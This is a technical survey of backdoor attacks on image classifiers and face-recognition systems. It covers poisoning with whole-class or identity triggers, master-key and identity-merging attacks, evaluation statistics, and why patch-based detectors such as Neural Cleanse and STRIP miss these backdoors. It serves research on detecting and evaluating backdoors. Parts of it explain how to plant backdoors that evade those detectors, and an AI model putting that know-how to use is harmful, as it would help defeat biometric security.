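The similarity does make the experiment cleaner in one way. When Harikumar and her co-authors added CIFAR-10 cats to a traffic-sign dataset, the cats differed from the signs in photographic style as well as content, so the network could have learned to recognise pictures from the other dataset instead of cats. The network can't do this with VGGFace2.

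The distance between trigger and normal images also varies within the other pools. A CIFAR-100 superclass that includes cattle, camels and elephants is much closer to "horse" than fruit is. More than a tenth of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, so a random trigger class for an Imagewoof model could be another dog breed. An evaluator should therefore record the trigger class of every test model instead of labelling the whole pool "OOD".

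Strangers also appear far more often than pears when a face classifier is in use. A classifier for an office of 100 people would process visitors' faces every day and give each one an employee's name, with or without a backdoor. Many face systems can therefore reject unknown faces, which a closed-set classifier cannot do.

### What to measure, and on which images

A high ASR alone doesn't show that a test model is a good one. At least four measurements are necessary, and each exposes a different error:

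| Measurement | Error it exposes |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on normal images, compared with clean models | The poison has damaged the main task, so a detector may be noticing the damage |
| ASR on held-out trigger images | The backdoor has failed or works only on the training images |
| Share of the same trigger images that clean models give the target label | The target label comes from resemblance and not from poisoning |
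| Share of other OOD images that receive the target label | The backdoor responds to much more than the trigger class |

Suppose the target is an employee called Anna, and a poisoned model labels 38 of a stranger's 40 test photographs "Anna". If clean models do this with only one of the 40, the poison causes almost the whole effect. If they do it with 30, the stranger looks like Anna and the attack has added little. If the poisoned model also labels half of all other strangers "Anna", it has learned something closer to unfamiliar faces in general than to this stranger's face.

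Overall accuracy can hide damage to the target class. With 100 people and 40 test photographs each, a model that misidentifies four more of Anna's photographs loses 10 percentage points on Anna but only 0.1 points overall. The speed-limit signs in *BadNets* are a real example, so an evaluator should compare accuracy class by class.

Berta and colleagues made all four measurements for their CIFAR-10 and Imagenette pools, where the poisoned models were as accurate as the clean ones. For VGGFace2, they report only one average accuracy and one average ASR. With 100 names, a clean model would give a random stranger the target's name about 1% of the time on average, so resemblance can't explain an average ASR of 0.96, though it could explain part of the ASR of an individual model. They don't report how the poisoned face models label other strangers, although the 500 people in the second part of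 VGGFace2 would make this easy to test.

### Why the closest trigger class has to go

Berta and colleagues excluded the trigger class closest to a natural backdoor, which also made it less likely that a model in the pool would be wrongly recorded as clean or poisoned. For example, one CIFAR-100 superclass contains buses and pickup trucks, and a clean CIFAR-10 model would probably label many of them "truck" anyway. Adding these images to the training data with the label "truck" would hardly change the model, yet the evaluator would record it as poisoned. A detector that correctly found nothing unusual would then be scored as having missed a backdoor, and any threshold tuned on the pool would make the detector too sensitive.

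Excluding one class may not be enough, since a second vehicle superclass contains tractors and streetcars. The problem could be worse with faces, because one target may have several lookalikes among 500 strangers, and the only selection method described for the face experiment is a random choice. A limit is safer, such as rejecting every stranger whose photographs clean models label as the target more than 5% of the time, and several clean models are again better than one for this check.

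### How precise an ASR from 40 photographs is

With 38 successes in 40 photographs, the measured ASR is 95%. The usual estimate of its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{40}} \approx 0.034$$

A range of two standard errors in each direction would extend past 100%, so this approximation is poor here. The Wilson interval, which remains valid near 100%, runs from about 83% to 99%. A backdoor with a true ASR of 93% would succeed 40 times out of 40 in about one test in 20, so even that result wouldn't prove that the backdoor always works.

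The number of photographs varies by stranger. A stranger with only 80 has eight in the test set, so one failure lowers the ASR by 12.5 points. A CIFAR-100 superclass has 500 test images, and 450 successes would give a much narrower interval of 87% to 92%.

The reported ASR of 0.96 is an average over 14 models. If each model had a different stranger with an average number of photographs, the average would be based on about 500 images and would probably be accurate to within a few points. But it doesn't show whether every backdoor succeeded about 96% of the time or whether 13 nearly always worked and one failed half the time. An evaluator who wants to know why a detector missed a particular model needs that model's ASR.

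### Youden's J

Once the status of the test models is certain, the evaluator can score a detector on them. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned models that it flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of clean models that it passes. Youden's J combines them:

$$J = \mathrm{TPR} + \mathrm{TNR} - 1$$

A detector that flags 12 of 14 poisoned models and passes 13 of 14 clean ones has

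$$J = \frac{12}{14} + \frac{13}{14} - 1 = \frac{11}{14} \approx 0.79$$

J is 1 for perfect separation and averages 0 for guessing. A negative value means the detector did worse than guessing. If a detector labels every model clean, its TNR is 1 and its TPR is 0, so J is 0. Its accuracy would still be high if most of the test models were clean.

With 14 models of each kind, J depends only on the total number of correct decisions, and each additional one raises it by 1/14, or about 0.07. The evaluator can therefore calculate how often pure guessing would do as well. A J of 0.36 requires 19 correct decisions out of 28, and the probability of at least that many from coin tosses is

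$$p = \sum_{k=19}^{28} \binom{28}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{28} \approx 0.044$$

This is the lowest J with a p-value under the conventional limit of 0.05. Berta and colleagues give these values, along with the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

| Correct decisions out of 28 | J | p-value | Lower limit for the true J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.29 | 0.092 | −0.06 |
| 19 | 0.36 | 0.044 | 0.01 |
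| 21 | 0.50 | 0.006 | 0.16 |
| 25 | 0.79 | 0.00001 | 0.49 |
| 28 | 1.00 | 0.000000004 | 0.80 |

A detector with a J of 0.36 is therefore probably better than chance, but it could be only very slightly better. Even a detector that classifies all 28 models correctly could have a true J of only 0.80. Differences between detectors are even less certain. On a single pool, the difference between 0.79 and 0.71 is one model.

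The p-values are also valid only if the evaluator chose the detector and its settings in advance. Berta and colleagues compared 100 combinations of settings for their method. Among 100 independent detectors that only guess, about four would reach 0.36 by luck, so anyone who picks the best of many settings should test it again on new models. The calculation also assumes 28 independent decisions, but in these experiments the threshold for each decision came from the other 27 models in the pool. The decisions are therefore not fully independent, and the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the table suggests.

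J also gives missed backdoors and false alarms equal weight, and it does not account for how common backdoors are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models on the market are poisoned and the detector from the example tests all 1,000. It would flag about nine of the poisoned models and about 71 of the 990 clean ones, so only about one alarm in nine would be correct. An evaluator who intends to accuse a supplier would want far fewer false alarms, even if that lowered J. Berta and colleagues note that an authority with such a preference can calibrate the threshold with another measure.

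## Face systems that compare faces instead of choosing a class

The VGGFace2 classifier in the previous section chose from 100 fixed names. Systems at office doors and border gates rarely work this way, because people join and leave often and the operator doesn't want to retrain a network each time. Most deployed systems instead use a network that turns any face into a list of numbers, then compare the lists. This changes what a backdoor has to do and how an evaluator measures it.

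### From a photograph to a match

*SoK* (2025), in which Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues test backdoors in complete face-recognition systems, describes how these systems usually work. A detector finds the face and marks points such as the eyes. Software then rotates and crops the face to a standard position, and an anti-spoofing network checks that a live person is in front of the camera, not a printed photograph or a screen. A feature extractor computes the face's embedding, a vector that often has 512 numbers, and a matcher compares it with the embeddings stored when people enrolled.

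Developers train the extractor so that photographs of one person give vectors pointing in almost the same direction, while different people's vectors point in very different directions. A common measure for two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine distance:

$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The system declares a match if the distance is below a threshold. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a threshold of 0.25. Two photographs of the actor Rowan Atkinson are 0.12 apart, so they match. A photograph of Bruce Lee is 1.32 away from Atkinson's and doesn't match. But the network has a backdoor, and when Lee's picture carries a checkerboard pattern, the distance falls to 0.19 and the system matches Lee to Atkinson.

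In verification, a person claims an identity, for example by presenting a passport, and the system makes one comparison. In identification, there is no claim, and the system compares the face with everyone enrolled. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that it rejects. A stricter threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

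Identification multiplies the chances of a false match. If each comparison has an FMR of *f* and the errors are independent, the probability that a stranger matches at least one of *n* enrolled people is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

With an FMR of 0.1%, the chance that a stranger matches at least one enrolled person is about 10% for 100 people and over 99% for 5,000. A stranger matching somebody in a large database is therefore not unusual by itself.

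### Why the 100-person result does not carry over

The target in the classifier experiment was one of the network's output classes, but a comparison system has no output classes. Anna enrols with a photograph after training has finished, and the extractor computes an embedding for her even if it has never processed her face. Such a system is called open-set because it has to handle people who were not in its training data. An attacker who poisons the training data may not know who Anna is, so he can't simply label a stranger's photographs with her name.

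A system that compares faces can also require a minimum similarity, whereas a closed-set classifier names whoever gets the highest score, however low that score is. Suppose a stranger's embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.30 to Anna's and at most 0.25 to anyone else's. A system that always picks the nearest person would return "Anna", but one that requires a similarity of 0.5 would reject him. An ASR of 0.96 on a classifier shows that the target's score was nearly always the highest, but not whether the similarity would meet such a threshold.

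An open-set system routinely receives photographs of strangers and should reject most of them. The useful baseline is therefore the clean model's false match rate (FMR) on the same pairs of photographs.

### One face that matches everyone

*A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) presents a backdoor that makes the attacker's face match every enrolled person, so he doesn't have to choose a victim. The trigger is his own unmodified face. He must control the whole training process, as a company that trains models for others would, but he doesn't need to know who will enrol.

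Guo and his co-authors use a verification network that takes two photographs, extracts features from each, and passes the absolute differences between the features to two final layers that output "same person" or "different people". They trained the final layers on pairs of VGGFace2 photographs. In a small share of the pairs, one picture showed the attacker and the label was falsely "same person". They removed 564 people who also appeared in their test data, which left 8,077.

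The three researchers took turns playing the attacker. Each supplied ten photographs for training and three others for testing, taken with different cameras, backgrounds and lighting. The test compared each test photograph with one photograph per person of 5,749 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test collection.

| Share of poisoned training pairs | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Success with one attempt | Success within three attempts |
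|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 94.5% | 0.6–1.8% | 1.5–2.7% |
| 1% | 93.5–94.3% | 56–79% | 84–86% |
| 2% | 93.1–94.3% | 82–97% | 95–99% |
| 3% | 93.2–94.4% | 85–98% | About 99% |

The clean model's results rule out resemblance as an explanation. The backdoored network had not started to accept strangers in general either, because it would then have lost far more accuracy on the ordinary test, which included 3,000 pairs of different people. The weakest result at 3% came from a photograph taken from the side, while most of that attacker's training pictures were frontal. This fits the earlier advice that trigger images should cover the variety of the class. On frames from YouTube videos, one attacker succeeded within three attempts 99.5% of the time, against 4.4% for the clean model.

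The poисoned pairs used only ten photographs, but at a 1% poisoning rate these appeared in about 200,000 of the more than 20 million training pairs. The ordinary accuracy is low for this kind of system, since networks that compare embeddings directly can exceed 99% on LFW.

A bigger limit is the architecture. The final layers in this network are trainable, so they can learn an exception for one face. A plain distance threshold has nothing to train, and geometry works against the attacker. Suppose the enrolled people's embeddings *e*₁ to *e*ₙ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, which is roughly what a good extractor produces. For any attacker's embedding *m* of length one,

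$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m \cdot e_i)^2 \le 1$$

An attacker who needs a similarity of at least *s* to each person can match at most 1/*s*² people, which is 11 when *s* = 0.3. This limit is approximate because real embeddings aren't exactly perpendicular, but it suggests that matching everyone would require pushing all the embeddings closer together, which would ruin ordinary recognition.

Le Roux and colleagues found something close to this when they tried to train universal matches into extractors that use large-margin losses, the current standard training methods, which push different people's embeddings apart. The success rate never exceeded 15.2%, and it was highest on the models that had learned their ordinary task worst. Their triggers were patterns, so the experiment doesn't exactly repeat the one by Guo and colleagues, but the geometric argument doesn't depend on the type of trigger.

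### Errors only on chosen people

An attacker might want errors on only one or two particular people. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) shows two such attacks. The first stops the system from recognising two photographs of a chosen person as the same individual, so a suspect could pass several street cameras without anyone linking the sightings. The second makes the system treat two chosen people as one, so either could use the other's passport. Ordinary photographs of these people trigger the errors.

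The attacker takes a trained extractor and changes only the weights of its last layer, using some pictures of the chosen people and no other data. He doesn't know who will be enrolled or what threshold the operator will set. He could then publish the result as a fine-tuned version of a well-known model. Screening the training data can't reveal the backdoor, because that data was clean.

The embeddings of one person's photographs point in nearly the same direction, like points clustered near the North Pole. Viewed from directly above, ignoring height, those points are scattered around the centre in every direction. Removing that shared direction from the embedding space scatters the person's embeddings in the same way. It barely changes the angles between other people's embeddings, because in a 512-dimensional space those angles depend little on that direction. Removing a different direction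 can instead make two people's clusters coincide.

Zehavi and his co-authors tested this on FaceNet, a popular extractor, with two sets of weights trained on different datasets. They ran 100 attacks for each setting. SLLFW is a harder version of LFW in which the two people in each non-matching pair look alike.

| Training data | Test data | Ordinary accuracy, before and after splitting one person | Success, splitting one person | Success, merging two people |
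|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | LFW | 99.35%, 99.32% | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| CASIA-WebFace | LFW | 98.30%, 98.33% | 97.7% | 89.7% |
| VGGFace2 | SLLFW | 94.85%, 94.69% | 99.5% | 77.5% |
| CASIA-WebFace | SLLFW | 92.75%, 92.68% | 99.5% | 67.5% |

The drop on SLLFW comes from the threshold. Because the test includes lookalikes, the best threshold is stricter, and fewer of the merged pairs fall below it. A stricter threshold also makes it easier to split a person. An operator can therefore weaken the impersonation attack by tuning the threshold on lookalikes, but this also causes more false non-matches.

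Two people don't need to look alike to be merged. Photographs of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson matched 98.5% of the time in the altered model. One model can also hold several of these backdoors. When ten celebrities were split, the attack succeeded more than 96% of the time for each, and ordinary accuracy fell only to 98.87%. Zehavi and colleagues report that an earlier weight-editing attack by Dumford and Scheirer, which made one person pass as another, succeeded about 37% of the time on average.

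They argue that detectors which look for a small added pattern have nothing to find here, though they did not run such detectors. Deleting a direction lowers the rank of the last weight matrix, so its outputs no longer span all the dimensions. This makes the simple version detectable, but they also describe a variant that restores the rank, so a full-rank matrix is not evidence that a model is clean.

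### Closed-set attacks in an open-set system

Most published attacks on "face recognition" target classifiers with a fixed list of names. Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, tested what happens when someone uses such a poisoned model to compare faces. Their triggers were digital and physical sunglasses, a hat, a mask and a red square, so every one was an object or a pattern. They trained on between 5 and 100 people and tested four face-recognition models. These are the results on LFW for 100 people and the hat, with the threshold set to an FMR of 0.1%:

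| Model | FNMR, ordinary photographs | FNMR, photographs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 44.6% | 71.6% |
| ArcFace | 41.0% | 26.4% |
| MagFace | 53.8% | 86.3% |
| QMagFace | 63.3% | 60.7% |

The last column shows how often the trigger failed to produce a match with the target. On ArcFace, the trigger worked about 74% of the time, which an attacker might accept, but the same model rejects 41% of genuine pairs, so no customer would install it. On MagFace, with the red square and another test collection, the backdoor failed 99.1% of the time and the system rejected 87.6% of genuine pairs.

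It is harder to tell how much of this damage the poison caused. FaceNet's error on ordinary photographs fell from 92.7% with 5 people in training to 44.6% with 100, so a good part of the damage probably comes from training on so few faces. That still makes it difficult to generalise from a 100-person classifier, because its features may be poor at comparing strangers even without a backdoor.

Voth and colleagues propose a different training objective, the Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss. According to Dane's (2023) bachelor's thesis on the method, one part of the loss preserves normal behaviour when the trigger is absent, and another produces the malicious behaviour when it is present. Dane calls the attack highly effective. The attacker has to control the training procedure as well as the data.

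Le Roux and colleagues later showed that an attacker doesn't always need to control the training procedure. They fine-tuned five kinds of large-margin extractor on a training set with thousands of people, and changed only the data. The attack succeeded up to 100% of the time, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. So the failure that Voth and her co-authors measured seems specific to small classifiers used as extractors, and poisoned data can work in an open-set system. In one test, the backdoor worked more than 99% of the time when 0.05% of the training images carried the trigger, but failed almost completely at 0.01%.

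### Backdoors in a complete pipeline

Those extractor attacks need an accomplice. An insider enrols while wearing the trigger, and afterwards anyone who wears it matches the insider. In a real installation, the picture must also get past the detector and the anti-spoofing network. Le Roux and colleagues tested 20 combinations of networks and 15 attack scenarios, each with a backdoor in at most one network. They multiply the rates at which the trigger gets through each stage:

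$$\text{survival rate} = P_{\text{detected}} \times P_{\text{accepted as live}} \times P_{\text{false match}}$$

For a small patch in one pipeline, this is 0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978, or about 20%. The extractor's backdoor almost always works, but the anti-spoofing stage stops most of the pictures. A faint wave pattern across the whole face reached 71%. The highest rate in that pipeline, 93%, came from a backdoor in the detector. It made the detector misplace the eyes and mouth so badly that the extractor gave similar embeddings to different people's distorted faces.

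These percentages are more reliable for comparing attacks than for predicting how a deployed system would behave. Le Roux et al. report a false rejection rate of 96% on ordinary live faces for the clean anti-spoofing network in this pipeline. Either that figure is mislabeled or the pipeline would reject nearly all its users.

The trigger in the live test was a beige sticky note held in the hand. The extractor's success rate was 100% on digital images. With ten volunteers in front of a camera, the survival rate was about 70% for pictures from the same day and about 20% for pictures from different days, probably because conditions such as the light had changed. None of the triggers in the study was a person. A person who shows his own face presents no spoof for the anti-spoofing network to detect, so that bottleneck may not apply to him, but light and pose would still vary.

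Le Roux and his co-authors also tried a defence that drops the ten identities the extractor learns fastest during early training. This defence removed the backdoor in all five kinds of extractor, apparently because a fixed patch is easier to learn than a face. It would probably not help when the trigger is a person rather than a patch, since photographs of two people under one name should be harder to learn than photographs of one person.

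### Two detectors from Idiap

Researchers at Idiap, a Swiss institute, have developed two ways to find backdoors in face networks. In both sets of experiments, the trigger was a digital pattern on the face of one particular impostor. The network was still supposed to recognise the impostor as himself when the pattern was absent.

Unnervik and Marcel (2022), in *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, detect backdoors from a network's weights alone. They train several clean networks, treat the rows and columns of one layer's weight matrix as points, and fit a statistical model to where those points usually lie. They classify a network as backdoored if its weights are improbable under that model. They fitted the model to 18 clean FaceNets and tested it on 12 other clean ones and 22 with backdoors, whose triggers included an eyebrow, a flower, a white square and a checkerboard.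 With the best-fitting statistical model, some threshold separated the two groups perfectly.

The conditions favoured the detector, though. All the networks started from the same pretrained weights, and training changed only the last two layers, one of which the detector examined. A supplier could start from other weights or hide the backdoor in another layer. The detector also needs the clean part of the training data, and despite the perfect separation, a buyer wouldn't know in advance where to put the threshold.

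The model-pairing method by Unnervik and colleagues checks each image while the system is in use. Two different networks process the same face, and a simple linear formula, fitted on unlabelled photographs, translates one network's embedding into the other's space. If the translated embedding is far from the second network's own, the system treats the result as unreliable. Unnervik and colleagues report that this distance can expose a backdoor even when both networks have one. The method would fail if both had the same backdoor. Le Roux and colleagues say that it needs at least one network known to be clean, but Unnervik and colleagues explicitly don't assume this.

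The test triggers were a large checkerboard and a small square. On average, the large one worked 98.7% of the time and the small one 39.4%, with wide differences between networks. Unnervik and his co-authors kept only networks where the trigger worked more than 80% of the time. Unnervik's thesis, *Performing and Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms* (2024), brings both detectors together and studies how the choice of impostor and victim affects an attack.

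Neither method searches for a pattern, so both might work when the trigger is a person. Pairing looks more promising, because an independently trained second network is unlikely to place the impostor close to the victim. But the signal could be weaker for the merged identities of Zehavi and colleagues. Their alteration moves both people to a point halfway between them, about 45 degrees from each original embedding, so the cosine similarity to the original is about 0.71. It would be near zero if a backdoor moved the impostor all the way to the victim. Whether 0.71 is low enough to reveal the backdoor depends on how closely two clean networks' embeddings match on ordinary faces.

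### How often the trigger was a person

| Work | What it tests | Trigger | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Attack | The attacker's unmodified face | Person |
| Zehavi and colleagues | Attack | Unmodified faces of one or two chosen people | Person |
| Voth and colleagues | Attack | Sunglasses, hat, mask, red square | Object or pattern |
| Le Roux and colleagues | Attack on whole pipelines | Patches, glasses, mask, wave pattern, sticky note | Object or pattern |
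| Unnervik and Marcel | Detector | Eyebrow, flower, square, checkerboard | Pattern on one person's face |
| Unnervik and colleagues | Detector | Checkerboard, small square | Pattern on one person's face |

Only two of the six works use a whole identity as the trigger, and both are attacks. They are good evidence that such a backdoor can exist in a system that compares faces, but both used FaceNet-type feature extractors on stored photographs, and neither tested the large-margin extractors or a live camera. There is even less evidence on detection, because both Idiap detectors were tested only on backdoors triggered by added patterns. Their perfect or promising results therefore don't show how often they would miss a backdoor triggered by one person's unaltered face.

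## What detectors built for patch triggers find

Most published backdoor detectors come from work on patch triggers. Two groups have tested several of them on classifiers whose trigger is a whole class. Harikumar and colleagues used their traffic-sign and CIFAR-10 models in 2021, and Berta and colleagues later used their pools of 14 clean and 14 poisoned models. The detectors mostly did no better than guessing, and one difference in training probably explains much of this.

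To plant a patch trigger, an attacker might train the model on pictures of trucks that carry the patch and are labeled "horse", so the patch has to outweigh everything in the picture that indicates a truck. If the trigger is instead an out-of-distribution class such as fruit, the trigger pictures contain no truck, so training does not require fruit to outweigh truck features. Most patch detectors measure, directly or indirectly, how easily something overrides the normal content of an image.

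### Neural Cleanse and the smallest patch

The best-known method is that of Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*. For each class *t*, an optimiser looks for a small patch that turns ordinary pictures of all other classes into *t*. The patch consists of a pattern Δ and a mask *m*, whose values between 0 and 1 determine how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta, \qquad \min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

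The first term in the minimum is the classification error for label *t*, and the second penalises large masks. The weight λ changes during the search so that the patch keeps working on more than 99% of the pictures. Each class ends up with a mask size *L*, and the detector calculates how unusual that size is:

$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|L - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. A class counts as poisoned if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. For example, if the median mask covers 100 pixels and the MAD is 10, the mask has to cover fewer than about 70 pixels.

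This method works well on patch triggers. Wang and colleagues tested six poisoned models, four of them face classifiers, and all had an index above 3, while the matching clean models stayed below 2. In a face classifier for 1,283 people, the method wrongly flagged 23 names as well as correctly flagging the poisoned one.

The method becomes less reliable as the patch grows, and an OOD trigger fills the whole picture. On traffic signs of 32 × 32 pixels, the method failed once the white square was larger than 14 × 14, or 19% of the picture. The limit was 18% for handwritten digits and 39% for the 1,283 faces.

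The search also starts from the wrong images. It looks for something to add to images of trucks, but the attacker simply submits images of fruit. In the two-feature example from earlier, an image of class B at (−2, 0) becomes an A in the clean model if *u* rises by more than 2. In the poisoned model, raising *v* by more than 2 also works. The total change needed is the same in both models, so a detector that measures it would find nothing unusual.

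Wang and colleagues define a backdoor as a pattern added to an input, and they class a photograph of Obama labelled "Bill Gates" as ordinary data poisoning. By that definition, training a model to classify a stranger as an employee doesn't create a backdoor, and they never claimed to cover this case.

Harikumar and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on their 20 models with cats, trucks or road signs as triggers. It flagged six of the ten traffic-sign models and three of the ten CIFAR-10 models, each time identifying the wrong target class, and classified the other 11 as clean. Of the two models with lookalike triggers, it flagged the "keep right" model for a wrong class and classified the automobile model as clean.

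The ten wrong-class alarms were for backdoored models, but they count as partial successes only if Neural Cleanse flags clean models much less often. Harikumar and colleagues don't report how often it flags clean models, and they suspect that its output on the backdoored ones is close to random.

Flagging the wrong class also makes the repair useless. Wang and colleagues remove a patch backdoor by training the model for one more pass on a small clean sample of the training data, with the reconstructed patch added to a fifth of the images and the correct labels kept. This cut the success rate of the original patches to 6.7% or less. If the trigger were a cat, the same procedure would teach the model to ignore a patch that the attacker never used.

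### K-Arm: the same search, made faster

Some patches work only on one victim class, such as stop signs. To find them, a scanner has to try every ordered pair of classes as well as every class by itself, which for *N* classes makes

$$N + N(N-1) = N^2$$

searches. That is 100 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for the 100-person face classifier. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, avoid completing them all. K-Arm runs every search briefly and then keeps choosing one to continue. It usually picks a search whose patch is already small or has been shrinking fast, and 30% of the time it picks one at random. If the smallest patch at the end is below a fixed size, K-Arm reports a backdoor.

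The best version of Shen and colleagues' detector correctly classified 89% to 91% of the clean and polygon-patch models in TrojAI rounds 2 to 4, taking about three to six minutes per model. Shen and colleagues explicitly exclude large triggers.

Before searching, K-Arm can also discard every class whose logit is rarely among the top quarter on normal pictures. This shortcut relies on the trigger being a patch. It assumes that the attacker has put the patch on many normal pictures and given them the target label, which teaches the model to associate that label with normal content too. Fruit pictures used as a trigger create no such association with trucks or birds, so the shortcut could discard the attacker's target class. Berta and colleagues had K-Arm examine all pairs of classes, which presumably avoided the problem.

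K-Arm's Youden's J was only 0.36 on standard CIFAR-10 models and 0.00 on Imagenette (0 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). Berta and colleagues think K-Arm probably failed because there was no small trigger to find.

### Ex-Ray: is the patch made of natural features?

Small patches can also change the predictions of clean models. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports a 25 × 25 pixel patch that made a clean ImageNet model classify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos. The patch resembled a junco's eye and beak. A scanner that relies only on patch size would report a backdoor, although the patch reflects a real difference between the two birds.

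Ex-Ray checks patches that another scanner has already found. For a patch that turns class V into class T, it computes two sets of neurons in a late layer. The first set, *M*₁, distinguishes normal V pictures from normal T pictures: if the values of these neurons are swapped between a V and a T, both labels change. The second, *M*₂, does the same for V pictures with and without the patch. Ex-Ray considers the patch natural if the two sets overlap enough:

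$$\sum \min(M_1, M_2) > \beta \cdot \min\Big(\sum M_1, \sum M_2\Big)$$

If the sets contain 10 and 12 neurons and share nine, then with β at 0.8 the patch counts as natural, because nine is more than 0.8 × 10. If they share only two, the patch relies on features that don't normally separate the two classes, and Ex-Ray still reports a backdoor.

In round 2 of TrojAI, the scanner ABS flagged 254 of the 276 models backdoored with polygon patches, but also 218 of the 552 clean models. Adding Ex-Ray cut the false alarms to 19, but it also cut the correct detections to 198. That trade-off is worthwhile if false alarms are a serious problem. But Ex-Ray can only remove alarms, so it can't find a backdoor that ABS missed.

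Ex-Ray looks more promising for semantic backdoors than a plain size test, because a patch made of fruit features should differ from the features that usually distinguish trucks from horses. The published version, *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), presents it as a method for large and pervasive triggers. But the first scanner must still produce a pattern that makes the model classify trucks as horses, and the easiest such pattern may be part of a horse. Ex-Ray would then correctly call the pattern natural and pass the poisoned model as clean. Its best J on Imagenette was 0.21.

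### Blending or brightening the input

STRIP tests incoming images while the classifier is in use. It blends each image with a set of normal ones and records the predicted probabilities. A stop sign with a yellow square as the trigger still has the square after blending, so the model keeps predicting "speed limit". Predictions for an ordinary stop sign vary more, and STRIP measures this variation as their average entropy. It rejects an image if the entropy is below a threshold that 99% of normal images exceed.

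A cat has no small part that decides the label by itself. Once a traffic sign covers it at half strength, the picture contains evidence for two labels, much like any other blend. Harikumar and colleagues measured how many trigger images STRIP accepted as normal:

| Trigger | Traffic-sign classifier | CIFAR-10 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| One photograph with slight noise | 40% | 60% |
| OOD class (average of ten models) | 91.0% | 99.2% |
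| Lookalike class (one model) | 100% | 92% |

STRIP's threshold is set to accept about 99% of normal images, and it accepted 99.2% of the road signs, so it could not tell them from normal images. On the traffic-sign classifiers it rejected 9% of the cats and trucks, more than the 1% expected for normal images but too few to stop an attacker. A different threshold would not help much, because the entropies of trigger and normal images overlap. The single photograph is easier to detect, perhaps because the model has memorised it rigidly, somewhat as it would a patch.

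SCALE-UP uses an observation similar to STRIP's, that images with a patch tend to keep their label when their pixel values are multiplied. Like STRIP, it can detect a backdoor only when a trigger image arrives. To judge a model without any trigger images, Berta and colleagues combined SCALE-UP's scores over a set of other images. They tried the training set, the test set and synthetic images generated from the model to resemble possible backdoor inputs. The training and test sets contain no trigger images, so they lack the inputs SCALE-UP was designed to recognise. The synthetic images gave the best result of the three on standard CIFAR-10 models, with J reaching 0.43.

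### Comparing adversarial perturbations

DFTND searches for two kinds of small changes that make a model fail, one that works on a single image and a universal one that works on many. In a clean model, the two should usually differ. A patch backdoor creates the same shortcut from every image, so both searches are likely to find it and produce similar changes. DFTND flags a model if its similarity score is above 100.

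Berta and colleagues found no CIFAR-10 model, clean or poisoned, with a score above 14.22. DFTND therefore classified them all as clean, and J was 0.00. This fits the idea that fruit creates no shortcut starting from a truck. The poisoned models might still have scored slightly higher than the clean ones, in which case a lower threshold would have helped, but J can't show this because it was calculated from the verdicts.

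The method is not especially strong on patches either. Shen and colleagues tested a related version, which uses a few clean images, on TrojAI models with polygon patches. Its accuracy was 85% in round 1 but only 60% to 65% in the next three rounds.

### Removing little-used neurons

Fine-pruning tries to remove a backdoor without first finding it. The defender runs normal pictures through the network and deletes the neurons that respond least, on the theory that neurons reserved for the trigger are inactive when it is absent.

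In the two-feature example this would work, because *v* is 0 on every normal image and deleting it removes the backdoor. But when Harikumar and colleagues pruned real networks, the models kept giving the target label to the trigger images from training, no matter how many neurons the researchers removed. Success on new trigger images fell slightly, but only after the researchers had deleted most of the layer. In the CIFAR-10 model with automobiles as the trigger, it rose.

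The likely explanation is that the network recognises a cat partly with neurons it also needs for traffic signs, such as those for edges and colours. Pruning has drawbacks with patch triggers too. When Wang and colleagues fine-pruned their own traffic-sign model, its normal accuracy dropped quickly.

### Which results are better than guessing

The table shows J on the CIFAR-10 and Imagenette pools of 28 models. A dash means Berta and colleagues report no value. The adversarially trained models learned to withstand changes of up to 4 or 8 units per pixel on a 0-to-255 scale.

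| Detector | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, 4 units | CIFAR-10, 8 units | Imagenette, standard | Imagenette, 4 units | Imagenette, 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-Arm | 0.36 | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DFTND | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – | – |
| Ex-Ray, test images | – | – | – | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Ex-Ray, training images | – | – | – | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| SCALE-UP, synthetic images | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
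| SCALE-UP, test images | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| SCALE-UP, training images | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

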